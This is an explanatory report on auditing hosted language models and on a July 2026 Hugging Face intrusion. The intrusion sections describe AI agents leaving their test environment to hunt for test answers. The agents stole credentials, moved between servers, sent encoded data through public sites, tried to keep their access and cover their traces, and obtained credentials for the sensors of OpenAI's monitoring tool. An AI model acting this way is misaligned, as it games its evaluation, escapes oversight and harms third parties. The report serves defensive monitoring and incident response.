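Comparing the service's answer to one question with a trusted copy's answer is not enough, because language models choose their words partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, never got an exact match on 100 questions between commercial services and their own copy of the same model. Differences in rounding and software were enough to change the text.

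Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared many answers at once. They used a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of samples could plausibly have come from the same source. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor sends the same 25 or so prompts to the service and to a reference copy with the same settings, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each.
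2. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token or character.
3. It adds the average number of matches among the service's answers to the average among the reference's answers, then subtracts twice the average between the two sets.
4. It shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and repeats the calculation. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

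Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average. If the service runs the advertised model, its answers should match the reference model's answers equally often, and the score is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they match the reference model's answers at only 10 positions on average, the score rises to 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4.

In simulations, the test typically detected a quantized or watermarked model 77% of the time. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text.) It always detected when one model had been replaced with another, except that it sometimes missed swaps between Llama models.

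In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's services differed from Meta's model about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than $1. The test could not show why a service differed. The cause could be an undisclosed quantized copy, a badly implemented setting or a different model.

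### Substituted models and resellers

A dishonest provider can make these tests much less effective by substituting the model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that sent 20% of requests to a quantized copy, model equality testing detected the substitution in about 5% of trials, no better than its false-alarm rate. A provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

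Simpler checks did no better. Asking a model its name revealed at most the model family and developer, and telling it to claim another identity often changed the answer. Standard benchmarks barely distinguished quantized models from the originals. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its quantized copy 77.8%.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked whether "shadow APIs" supply the models they advertise. These are unofficial resellers that offer models in countries where the developers do not sell them. The researchers found 17 such resellers in the code of 187 research papers, then tested eight models from each of three resellers. Their main method, fingerprinting, sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model.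 The "GPT-5" offered by two of the resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

In a controlled test, this method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so errors at that rate would explain fewer than one of the 11 mismatches. But two of the mismatches pointed to a larger model than the customer had ordered, which a provider trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute, so the method may sometimes confuse closely related models. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a match is evidence of which model is running but does not prove it.

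Passing the identity test did not guarantee normal performance either. Fingerprinting identified Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through each of them, compared with 84% through the official API. The resellers might have changed its settings, but the researchers could not establish the cause. The insurer's engineers should therefore check a service's identity and also test it on real insurance questions.

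A cheaper identity test uses the fact that models asked to pick a number at random tend to pick some numbers more often than others, and that these numbers differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put five multiple-choice questions of this kind to each service, 50 times each. Suppose the genuine model picks seven 60% of the time. In 50 tries it should pick seven about 30 times, and it would pick it 15 times or fewer in less than one audit in 50,000. The researchers run a test like this for each question and combine the results, so that a very unusual pattern on one question can raise an alarm even if the other four look normal.

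Across all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 current models with another, the test clearly separated honest services from replacements, even when both models came from the same family. However, it raised alarms when the model was genuine but its settings had changed. DeepSeek Flash passed no more than 1% of audits when the service added an instruction to answer in lowercase or in a structured format. An alarm does not prove fraud, but it is a reason to ask the provider what has changed.

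Miao and colleagues could also estimate the share of requests sent to a substitute model. In simulations of an even split between two models, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points with 50 answers per question, and by less than two with 500. The researchers assume that the provider treats test questions like any others, and leave the case of a provider that recognises them for future work.

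Cai and colleagues think the strongest protection would come from trusted hardware, meaning processors that isolate a running program and produce signed evidence of what it is. Customers could use this evidence to check which weights the service had loaded. In a test on one graphics processor handling 64 requests at once, the trusted hardware reduced output by less than 3%, although the first word of each answer took 16% longer to appear. Customers can't add this protection themselves, because the provider has to install the hardware and publish enough about its software for others to check the evidence.

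### Watching one service over time

A customer can check whether a service has changed since last week by comparing its current answers with earlier ones, without needing a reference copy. The test has to be cheap enough to repeat.

Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of several possible tokens. They contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour, for more than four months in all, and asked for one token in reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so most of these findings remain unconfirmed.

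Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they describe a method that detects changes using only a model's text output. The method uses prompts where two possible first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

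| Method | What the service must return | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | Under $1 per audit, or about $146 a year if run hourly | Misses occasional substitution |
| Five multiple-choice questions | Text | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit, or about $26 to $420 a year if run hourly | Changed settings set it off |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year if run hourly | Most services do not return them |
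| Nearly tied prompts | Text | About $2.20 a year if run hourly | Fails if the service hides the first tokens of the model's reasoning |

The hourly figures for the second method are its price per audit multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. The other three use OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 a year if run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore reported a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead accumulate evidence over successive checks of 800 short requests each. Their monitor detected a new model version or a quantized copy at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in temperature,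 the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

Real changes can be harmless. When the same monitor flagged a service run by Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. A customer still has good reason to repeat important tests after such an alarm, because the alarm does not show whether the new answers are worse.

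### Three faults that degraded Claude

A provider can miss a serious problem even though it knows which model it meant to run and can inspect its own servers. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, explains how they arose.

| Fault | What went wrong | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
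| Wrong servers | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | Began on 5 August, with a fix from 4 September that reached all of Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer | 25 August to 2 September |
| Dropped tokens | New code exposed a compiler bug that could remove the most likely next token from consideration | Began on 25 or 26 August, and ended on 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

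The first fault initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during the incident.

A small share of requests can affect many users because each user sends many messages. Even at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, a user who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server, if each had been routed independently. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

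Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, checked some answers by hand, and released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged model could still get the final answer right. Test results also varied considerably between runs. User reports were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms and affected platforms at different rates. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

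Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the fast, approximate calculation behind the third fault with an exact one. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because their reports had helped isolate the faults.

Something similar happened about six months later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a new series of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The first reduced the default amount of reasoning to stop the program from appearing frozen, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains. The second dropped earlier reasoning from conversations. The third added an instruction to be less wordy, which made the model's code worse. Anthropic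 acknowledges that its internal use and tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The model's weights stayed the same, so checking the hash of the model file would not have revealed any of the three changes.

### What a provider can log

Error rates can look normal while a model drifts, so *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking the length of answers, their similarity to earlier ones and some measure of whether they accomplish the task.

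If the insurer runs its own assistant, it can keep the records in the table below. The assistant currently has no tools, but the table covers tools for systems that have them.

| Record | What it could reveal | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and server | An unplanned update or misrouted requests | Low |
| Version of the system prompt, the standing instructions before each conversation | An edit that made answers worse | Low, unless the prompt includes customer details |
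| Tool calls | An agent that starts using a tool in an unusual way | High if the calls include names or policy numbers |
| Daily refusal rate | A stricter or weaker safety policy | Low |
| Length, language and repeated names in answers | Corrupted text, or sudden enthusiasm for one repair garage | Low if the insurer stores only totals |
| Full conversations | Problems that nobody thought to measure | High |

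These numbers can also change because customers' questions change. After a hailstorm, the assistant will discuss hail and repair garages more often even if the model is the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other possible sources of drift, including the documents a system retrieves, its tools and its policy on refusals. The insurer can separate some of these causes by sending the assistant the same test questions every day. If the answers to those questions change too, the cause is probably in the system.

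Full conversations are the most useful record for an investigation, but also the most intrusive. The insurer's customers may describe injuries, debts or a burglary. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. It acknowledges that this protected privacy but slowed the investigation in 2025, because engineers could not examine the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

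The insurer could reduce this conflict by calculating statistics as each answer goes out and storing only the numbers. It might also keep a small sample of conversations for a few weeks, with names removed and access limited to the people investigating faults. A button for reporting a bad answer would let customers choose to share other conversations. Version numbers contain no customer data, so privacy is little reason to leave them out.

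### How many answers to check

Suppose a fault affects a share *f* of requests, and a check detects a faulty answer with probability *d*. A randomly chosen answer then has probability *fd* of being both faulty and detected. If engineers check *n* independent answers, the chance of at least one correct alarm is 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*.

The table assumes a check of 500 answers that detects half of the faulty ones. The first four shares come from Anthropic's misrouting fault.

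| Requests affected | Share | Chance of at least one correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 in the worst hour | 16% | Almost 100% |
| Sonnet 4 when the fault began | 0.8% | 87% |
| Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service, at the peak | 0.18% | 36% |
| Requests through Google's cloud service (upper limit) | 0.0004% | 0.1% |
| A rare trigger | One in a million | 0.025% |

To have a 95% chance of detection, the engineers would need about 750 answers at a rate of 0.8%, but about six million at a rate of one in a million. The answers should also come from many separate conversations. When follow-up messages go to the same server, as they did at Anthropic, 500 answers from a few long conversations provide much less information than 500 from separate ones.

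The formula counts only correct alarms, which makes detection look easier than it is. If the check also wrongly flags 1% of good answers, 500 answers will produce about five false alarms. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests would add only two more, which is within ordinary variation. With 10,000 answers, the total would rise from about 100 to about 140, an increase that chance alone would rarely cause. This helps explain how a fault can affect thousands of people and still look like noise in the provider's tests.

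How answers are checked matters as much as how many are checked. Suppose 2% of the insurer's customers mention hail, and a reviewer has a 1% chance of becoming suspicious each time the assistant politely recommends a garage. A reviewer who reads 500 answers has a less than 10% chance of catching the planted behaviour. A program that counts how often each business appears would probably find it, because the same garage would appear about ten times.

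That approach works only because hail is a common subject. Customers may never type a trigger that is an arbitrary string. Sampling answers, like spot-checking training data, is therefore a good way to find common faults but not backdoors with rare triggers. Checking every answer is not much better. If one request per million contains the trigger, checking a million answers would give a 39% chance of catching the backdoor, along with about 10,000 false alarms. If the backdoor makes an agent send out passwords, the engineers are more likely to notice the network connection than the answer.

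## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The intruder that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked the servers that process datasets, so checking models' answers would not have exposed it. The company caught it by monitoring programs, credentials and network traffic, but only after the intruder had been inside for roughly two and a half days.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model. Five days later OpenAI announced that the models were its own. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), they had been taking a cybersecurity test and were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Early accounts described a single agent, but researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, put the number at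 roughly 700, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

### From a dataset to the company's private network

When someone uploads a dataset to the hub, a program called a worker opens it automatically, for example to show its first few rows on the website. The agents uploaded datasets that exploited this step in two ways. One made a worker return files from its own machine, including access tokens and other secrets. The other made a worker run the agents' code.

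noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed account by an IT company, adds that Hugging Face had restricted which web addresses a dataset could point to but not which local files. Reading those files did not require running any code, so a loader that merely refused to run code, the usual aim of safe loading for models, would not have prevented it. The agents would have gained much less if the worker's machine had held no secrets.

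The agents then used stolen credentials to get further. By 19:53 UTC on Saturday 11 July, they had full control of one server and were spreading across eleven. At 21:23 they connected a compromised server to the company's private network. At 22:43 they used a stolen credential that gave them administrator rights over several clusters, which are groups of servers managed as one system. The credential belonged to a shared account that had such broad rights only because of a configuration error.

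*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline that Hugging Face released on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze gives the daily totals.

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up ways to send commands |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading between servers |
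| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

The four and a half days of havoc described in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* cover the whole campaign, including the first two days, which the agents spent on other companies' systems. On the Saturday, they took an action every 11 seconds on average.

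### What the servers recorded

Telemetry, the servers' records of their own activity, can reveal an intruder even when the files that let the intruder in passed every check.

| Type of record | What it contains | Activity in July that it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Which program started, what started it and with what permissions | A dataset worker running commands and taking control of its server |
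| Credentials | Which account used a key, from where and for what | A shared account acting as administrator in several clusters |
| Network | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | A processing server joining the company's private network |

None of the three is enough by itself, because the attack had several stages. Elastic, which sells security software, says the agents ran code on a worker, collected credentials and then moved to other systems. A process record may show, for example, that a worker read a file of secrets, but not that someone used those secrets on another machine an hour later.

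Forlini reports that most of the agents' actions failed. Failures can help defenders, because a worker that does the same job every day should rarely keep requesting things it has no permission to use. The insurer from the earlier sections could set an alarm for repeated denied requests on its model server, whose normal work is equally repetitive.

Network monitoring was harder because the agents sent commands and stolen data through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself, instead of setting up their own servers. As noze points out, these sites have good reputations, so an alarm for known malicious addresses would not have gone off. A better alarm would detect traffic that is unusual for a particular machine. For example, a dataset worker probably never needs to open a text-sharing site, although an engineer's laptop may do so several times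 a day.

The agents had also encoded much of what they sent, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face recovered after working out the encoding. If staff had replaced only the credentials from that first search, many others might have remained usable.

Flow logs record how much data passes between machines but not its contents, so they are useful even when nobody can read the traffic. The agents had read an internal database, and Hugging Face used these logs to rule out that they had copied it in bulk.

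### Sorting alerts with a language model

Monitoring on this scale produces more alerts than people can investigate. Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach* estimates that an analyst can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts per shift. Prophet sells software that investigates alerts, so it benefits from a low estimate, but even a much higher one would not change the conclusion. Hugging Face sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 groups. If each group had raised one alert, an analyst handling 25 per shift would have needed about 250 shifts.

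Hugging Face therefore uses a language model for triage, which means deciding which alerts deserve attention first. In such systems, a program typically gives the model an alert with related records and prompts it to rate how serious the alert looks. For example, a fixed rule might give the same low priority to every alert about a worker starting an unfamiliar program. A language model could also take into account that the worker had just opened a dataset from a new account and then requested a credential it had never used before.

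Hugging Face says it discovered the compromise when its system connected several signals as parts of one event. Vectra AI, a security company, considers this the most transferable lesson of the incident.

Correlating warning signs helps distinguish intrusions from ordinary activity. Suppose an intruder is active on a server in one hour out of every 10,000. Three signs (an unfamiliar program, an unusual use of a credential and a new network connection) each appear independently in half of those hours and in 1% of ordinary ones. Based on one sign, without checking for the others, the chance of an intrusion is only 0.5%. Based on two signs it is 20%, and based on all three it is 93%.

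False alarms also fall sharply. Across 1,000 servers, each sign alone would raise about ten false alarms an hour. All three would appear together by chance only about once every six weeks.

This assumes that the signs are unrelated in ordinary hours, which is often untrue. A software update can start new programs, use new credentials and open new connections at once, so the monitor also needs a record of when engineers release updates. Waiting for all three signs to appear together would miss seven of every eight hours in which an intruder was active, so the monitor has to connect signs that appear hours apart or on different servers.

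### A weekend between signal and response

Hugging Face's two accounts give different impressions of how well correlation worked. The disclosure says that correlation exposed the intrusion. The later timeline, as noze summarises it, says that several monitoring systems produced signals during the attack but that the alerts did not receive the priority they deserved. noze concludes that the signals were never connected while the attack was running. That seems slightly too harsh, because the security team cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July, while the agents were still active. The two accounts are consistent if correlation worked, but late.

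The agents were inside Hugging Face mostly over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem, although the company did not say so directly in its disclosure.

On Saturday evening, the agents connected to the private network 90 minutes after taking control of their first server, and obtained administrator rights over several clusters 80 minutes after that. A responder who received an alert at 20:00 and isolated the affected servers within an hour might have prevented both steps. By Monday morning, the team had to treat every credential in those clusters as possibly stolen.

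Faster paging solves only part of this, because the new arrangement applies to high-severity signals and the July alerts apparently were not rated high enough. If that happened again, the responder would still not be paged. The insurer could test both the severity rating and the paging by staging a harmless imitation of an intrusion on a Saturday night and timing how long it takes someone to disconnect the server.

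### Repairs and replaced credentials

Hugging Face closed the two flaws in dataset processing, removed the agents from its clusters and rebuilt the compromised servers. It replaced the credentials known to be affected and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters and, according to noze, blocked programs there from reaching the cloud service that issues credentials to servers.

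Fixing the flaws alone would have left the agents with working keys. noze says they had obtained a key for creating new identity tokens, so staff had to replace that key because cancelling individual tokens would not have been enough.

The company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. For the insurer, that would mean replacing any token its servers use to download models and checking that the new one permits only downloads.

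### What the clean packages established

Hugging Face publishes Transformers and other software packages that many AI systems depend on. It also publishes container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The agents had gained access that let them change the company's source code. They opened a pull request, a proposed code change, to see how the automated build system would react. If they had planted malicious code in a popular package, the damage could have spread far beyond Hugging Face.

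The company found that its published images and packages matched their expected hashes. It also reviewed its source code and found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to the build process. A pull request normally needs a branch, so presumably none remained.

A matching hash is strong evidence that nobody altered a published file, provided that the expected hash dates from before the intrusion and came from somewhere the agents couldn't change it. But if an attacker had replaced a package for an hour and then restored it, the later comparison would still have found a match, and only release and download logs could reveal the switch. The separate review of the source code mattered because, if an attacker had changed the code before an official build, the expected hash would have described the malicious version. LiteLLM 1.107.0, which the project's own pipeline built from a malicious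 repository, would have passed a hash comparison.

Hashes also cannot show what an intruder has read, because copying a file leaves its hash unchanged. The agents gained access to five datasets that contained solutions to cybersecurity tests.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with the models, datasets and applications that users had uploaded. This is weaker evidence than a match against known hashes, although the later timeline also lists customers' models and datasets as unaffected. Users can check without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. If the insurer's engineers had recorded their model's hash before 9 July, they could download the same revision again and compare the hashes.

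The agents may also have done less damage because they were looking for test answers and had little reason to sabotage anything. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services used a setting that only simulates the result. The clean packages therefore do not show that Hugging Face's defences would have stopped someone with the same access who wanted to plant malware.

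### Forensics on an open-weight model

After cutting off the intruding agents, Hugging Face gave the complete log of more than 17,000 events to its own AI agents to work out what the intruder had done. Its agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The team first tried Claude Opus and Fable, two of Anthropic's commercial models, which refused much of the work. According to noze, the models' safeguards treated taking apart an attack program the same as launching one.

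The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a quantized copy on its own servers. The model identified how the agents had encoded their messages, which exposed the secrets that the plain search had missed. Because the model ran in-house, the logs and the stolen credentials in them never went to another company.

Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. The company hosts open-weight models and so benefits commercially from this advice, but the refusals did hinder it at a bad time. It also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Providers could instead verify incident responders in advance and give them fewer restrictions, which might solve the problem.

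An emergency model is itself an artifact from a hub. If the insurer keeps one, its engineers should pin the revision, check the files and run it in isolation, as they would with the model that serves customers. They should also practise with old logs, so that they discover before an incident if the model doesn't fit on the available hardware.

Even this reconstruction was incomplete. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation released in September, used evidence that the agents had left in public places. It describes many previously unreported actions, including the agents' attempts to remove traces of their work. The figure of 17,600 therefore covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the true total must be higher.

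### What OpenAI's monitoring noticed

OpenAI had its own chances to notice the problem, some of them weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, and its August technical report lists four.

| Date | What monitoring or staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
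| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service and took it offline, but cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the test that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came almost six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and it concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the two when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Vectra AI therefore gives OpenAI too much credit when it writes that both companies caught the activity independently.

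In June the monitoring tool flagged strange behaviour in a hacking test. People investigated the alert promptly but misjudged whether the behaviour was dangerous or merely part of the test. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates the company's report, which says only that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Stopping that test on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, would not necessarily have prevented the same thing from happening in a later test.

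On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the test until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, during that delay, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets belonging to OpenAI.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring of models' written reasoning finds something worrying. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. Under a similar rule for the security tool, staff would have paused the test on 19 July by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the theft. OpenAI's report leaves the decision to pause to staff and says that automatic shutdown is still in development, although CyberScoop describes the pause as automatic.

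The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The report does not say that the agents used them, but an intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI concludes that prevention, detection and response each need several independent controls, so that an attacker who defeats one still has to defeat the rest.

Hugging Face's clusters had a similar weakness. One misconfigured account had administrator rights over several of them, so they were not the separate barriers they appeared to be. The insurer could avoid this dependence in its own monitoring by sending the model server's records to a separate system. The server could add entries there but not read, change or delete existing ones, so an intruder who took over the server could not erase the evidence of how they got in.

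## An admission gate that combines the layers

The insurer's engineers can now verify a model's signature, scan its files, load it in isolation and monitor the server that runs it. Somebody still has to decide what to do when one of these checks gives no result or two of them conflict. In March 2026, Tan and colleagues proposed deciding this at an admission gate, a checkpoint that every artifact must pass before it enters a trusted environment, such as the servers where the insurer fine-tunes its models.

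This position paper describes a design and a plan for evaluating it but has no results, so it can't show how many attacks a gate would stop or how much work the gate would create.

### Twelve claims about an artifact

The gate uses claims, which are statements about an artifact that software can check against evidence. Training claims describe how the developer made the artifact. Release claims describe what it contains and what it needs to run safely.

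| Type | Claim | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data | The datasets, their versions or hashes, and how the developer sampled from them |
| Training | Code | Training scripts, configuration and the exact revision of the source code |
| Training | Software environment | Package versions, the base container image and critical libraries |
| Training | Settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seeds and similar choices |
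| Training | Hardware | Type of processor, with driver and tool versions |
| Training | The run itself | Start and end times, a checksum of the logs and hashes of the resulting files |
| Release | Identity | Name, version and hash, and optionally who signed |
| Release | Format | For example, safetensors only, with pickle ruled out |
| Release | Embedded code | Whether the artifact comes with its own code, converters or loaders |
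| Release | Scan results | Findings of each scan and the version of the scanner |
| Release | Tests | Results of basic checks that the model works |
| Release | Permissions | Access it needs to the network, files and graphics processors |

The developer writes the training claims as in-toto attestations, a standard format for signed statements about software, and signs them through Sigstore. The release claims go into an AI bill of materials, along with the scan reports and signatures. Both sets of claims identify the artifact by its hash.

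Tying claims to a file's hash is safer than tying them to its name. If a developer replaces the file behind the label "latest", claims tied to that label would appear to describe the new file. Claims tied to the hash would still apply only to the old file, so the gate would find none for the new one. For the same reason, an attacker can't attach a reputable model's claims to a different file.

The settings and hardware details appear only as hashes, so a developer can keep them secret, even from the insurer. If a dispute arises, the developer can disclose the originals, and anyone can confirm that they match the hashes.

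As with any provenance record, tying a claim to a file does not make the claim true or complete. A scan result can also be out of date, because the scanner may since have been updated to detect a new threat. The gate therefore needs to run its own scan even when the supplier provides a result.

### An unsigned checkpoint in an unsafe format

When an artifact arrives, the gate takes up to four steps:

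1. It checks the format of the files and claims, and applies its rules on safe loading.
2. It verifies any signatures and provenance attestations.
3. It scans software packages and any part of the artifact that could run code during loading.
4. For a high-risk artifact, it can add evidence from monitoring tools that the organisation already has.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and writes a machine-readable record of the reasons. Allowed artifacts still run with few permissions, limited file and network access, and central logging.

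Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that wants to fine-tune a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, from a public hub. The checkpoint is unsigned, and its format allows code to run during loading. The gate applies its format rules, then extracts and inspects any scripts in the files. It quarantines the checkpoint because there is too little evidence to trust it. The record lists the missing claims, the scan findings and possible remedies, such as converting the checkpoint to a permitted format or obtaining a signature.

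The insurer should require both conversion and a signature, or at least have an engineer explain why one is enough. Conversion removes the code but leaves the team with weights from an unknown source, while a signature identifies whoever signed the checkpoint but does not make a pickle file safe to open.

If the organisation has a suitable tool, it can also load the quarantined checkpoint in an isolated environment. The gate blocks the checkpoint if it then starts an unexpected program or tries to contact the network.

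The paper does not give a general rule for choosing between quarantine and blocking. The insurer could quarantine artifacts when evidence is missing and block them when there is evidence of harm or tampering:

| What the gate finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| Expected signer, safetensors weights, clean scan | Allow |
| No signature, safetensors weights, clean scan | Quarantine until an engineer confirms the source |
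| No signature, pickle weights, clean scan | Quarantine until an engineer confirms the source and converts the file in isolation |
| Scan did not finish | Quarantine |
| Signature does not match the files | Block |
| Model tries to send data out during an isolated test | Block |

A similar policy for software packages could still have admitted LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malicious release that the project's own pipeline signed, unless a scanner had flagged its code.

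Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on three kinds of attack. The first reconstructs an attack on PyTorch in which installers fetched a malicious public package because it had the same name as one of PyTorch's own packages. The second uses the malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found on Hugging Face, and the third uses models with planted backdoors.

They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so coverage will mean little without the false-alarm rate on harmless artifacts, which they also plan to measure. The backdoor test uses backdoored models that lack good provenance, so it would not show how the gate handles one with convincing records.

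### What an AI bill of materials records

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's packages, versions and licences. A company can search these lists to find the products affected by a newly discovered flaw in a package. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and training details.

The two main formats are CycloneDX, which Tan and colleagues use, and SPDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, which has separate sections for AI models and datasets. The AI section covers a model's identity, version, licence, architecture, test results, data sources, training configuration, and known limitations and risks.

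Neither format yet covers everything the gate needs. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with a list of security evidence and finds that neither explicitly provides for loading rules or the results of runtime tests. Organisations can add their own fields. For example, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX with a field for the SHA-256 hash of the model file. But unless organisations agree on which fields to add, one company's gate may be unable to interpret another's bill.

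A larger problem is that most public models don't disclose enough information to fill in a bill. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, that collects the information in a model's repository and scores the resulting bill out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

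| Information | Share of bills that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

Even the average score overstates how much information the bills contain about the models, because every bill earned full marks for fields such as the format name and serial number, which the tool can fill in without any information about the model. Nearly every bill also had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

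However, the tool may have caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 bills recorded the model's intended use, although developers often describe it on the model's page. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information could affect which fields appear.

A complete bill is not evidence of safety either. Many of the 269 models with the highest score were GGUF versions of well-known models, and GGUF is the format in which attackers hid a Windows program in November 2026. The fields the researchers counted do not include a hash of the model's files, and without one a gate cannot confirm that a bill describes the file it is checking.

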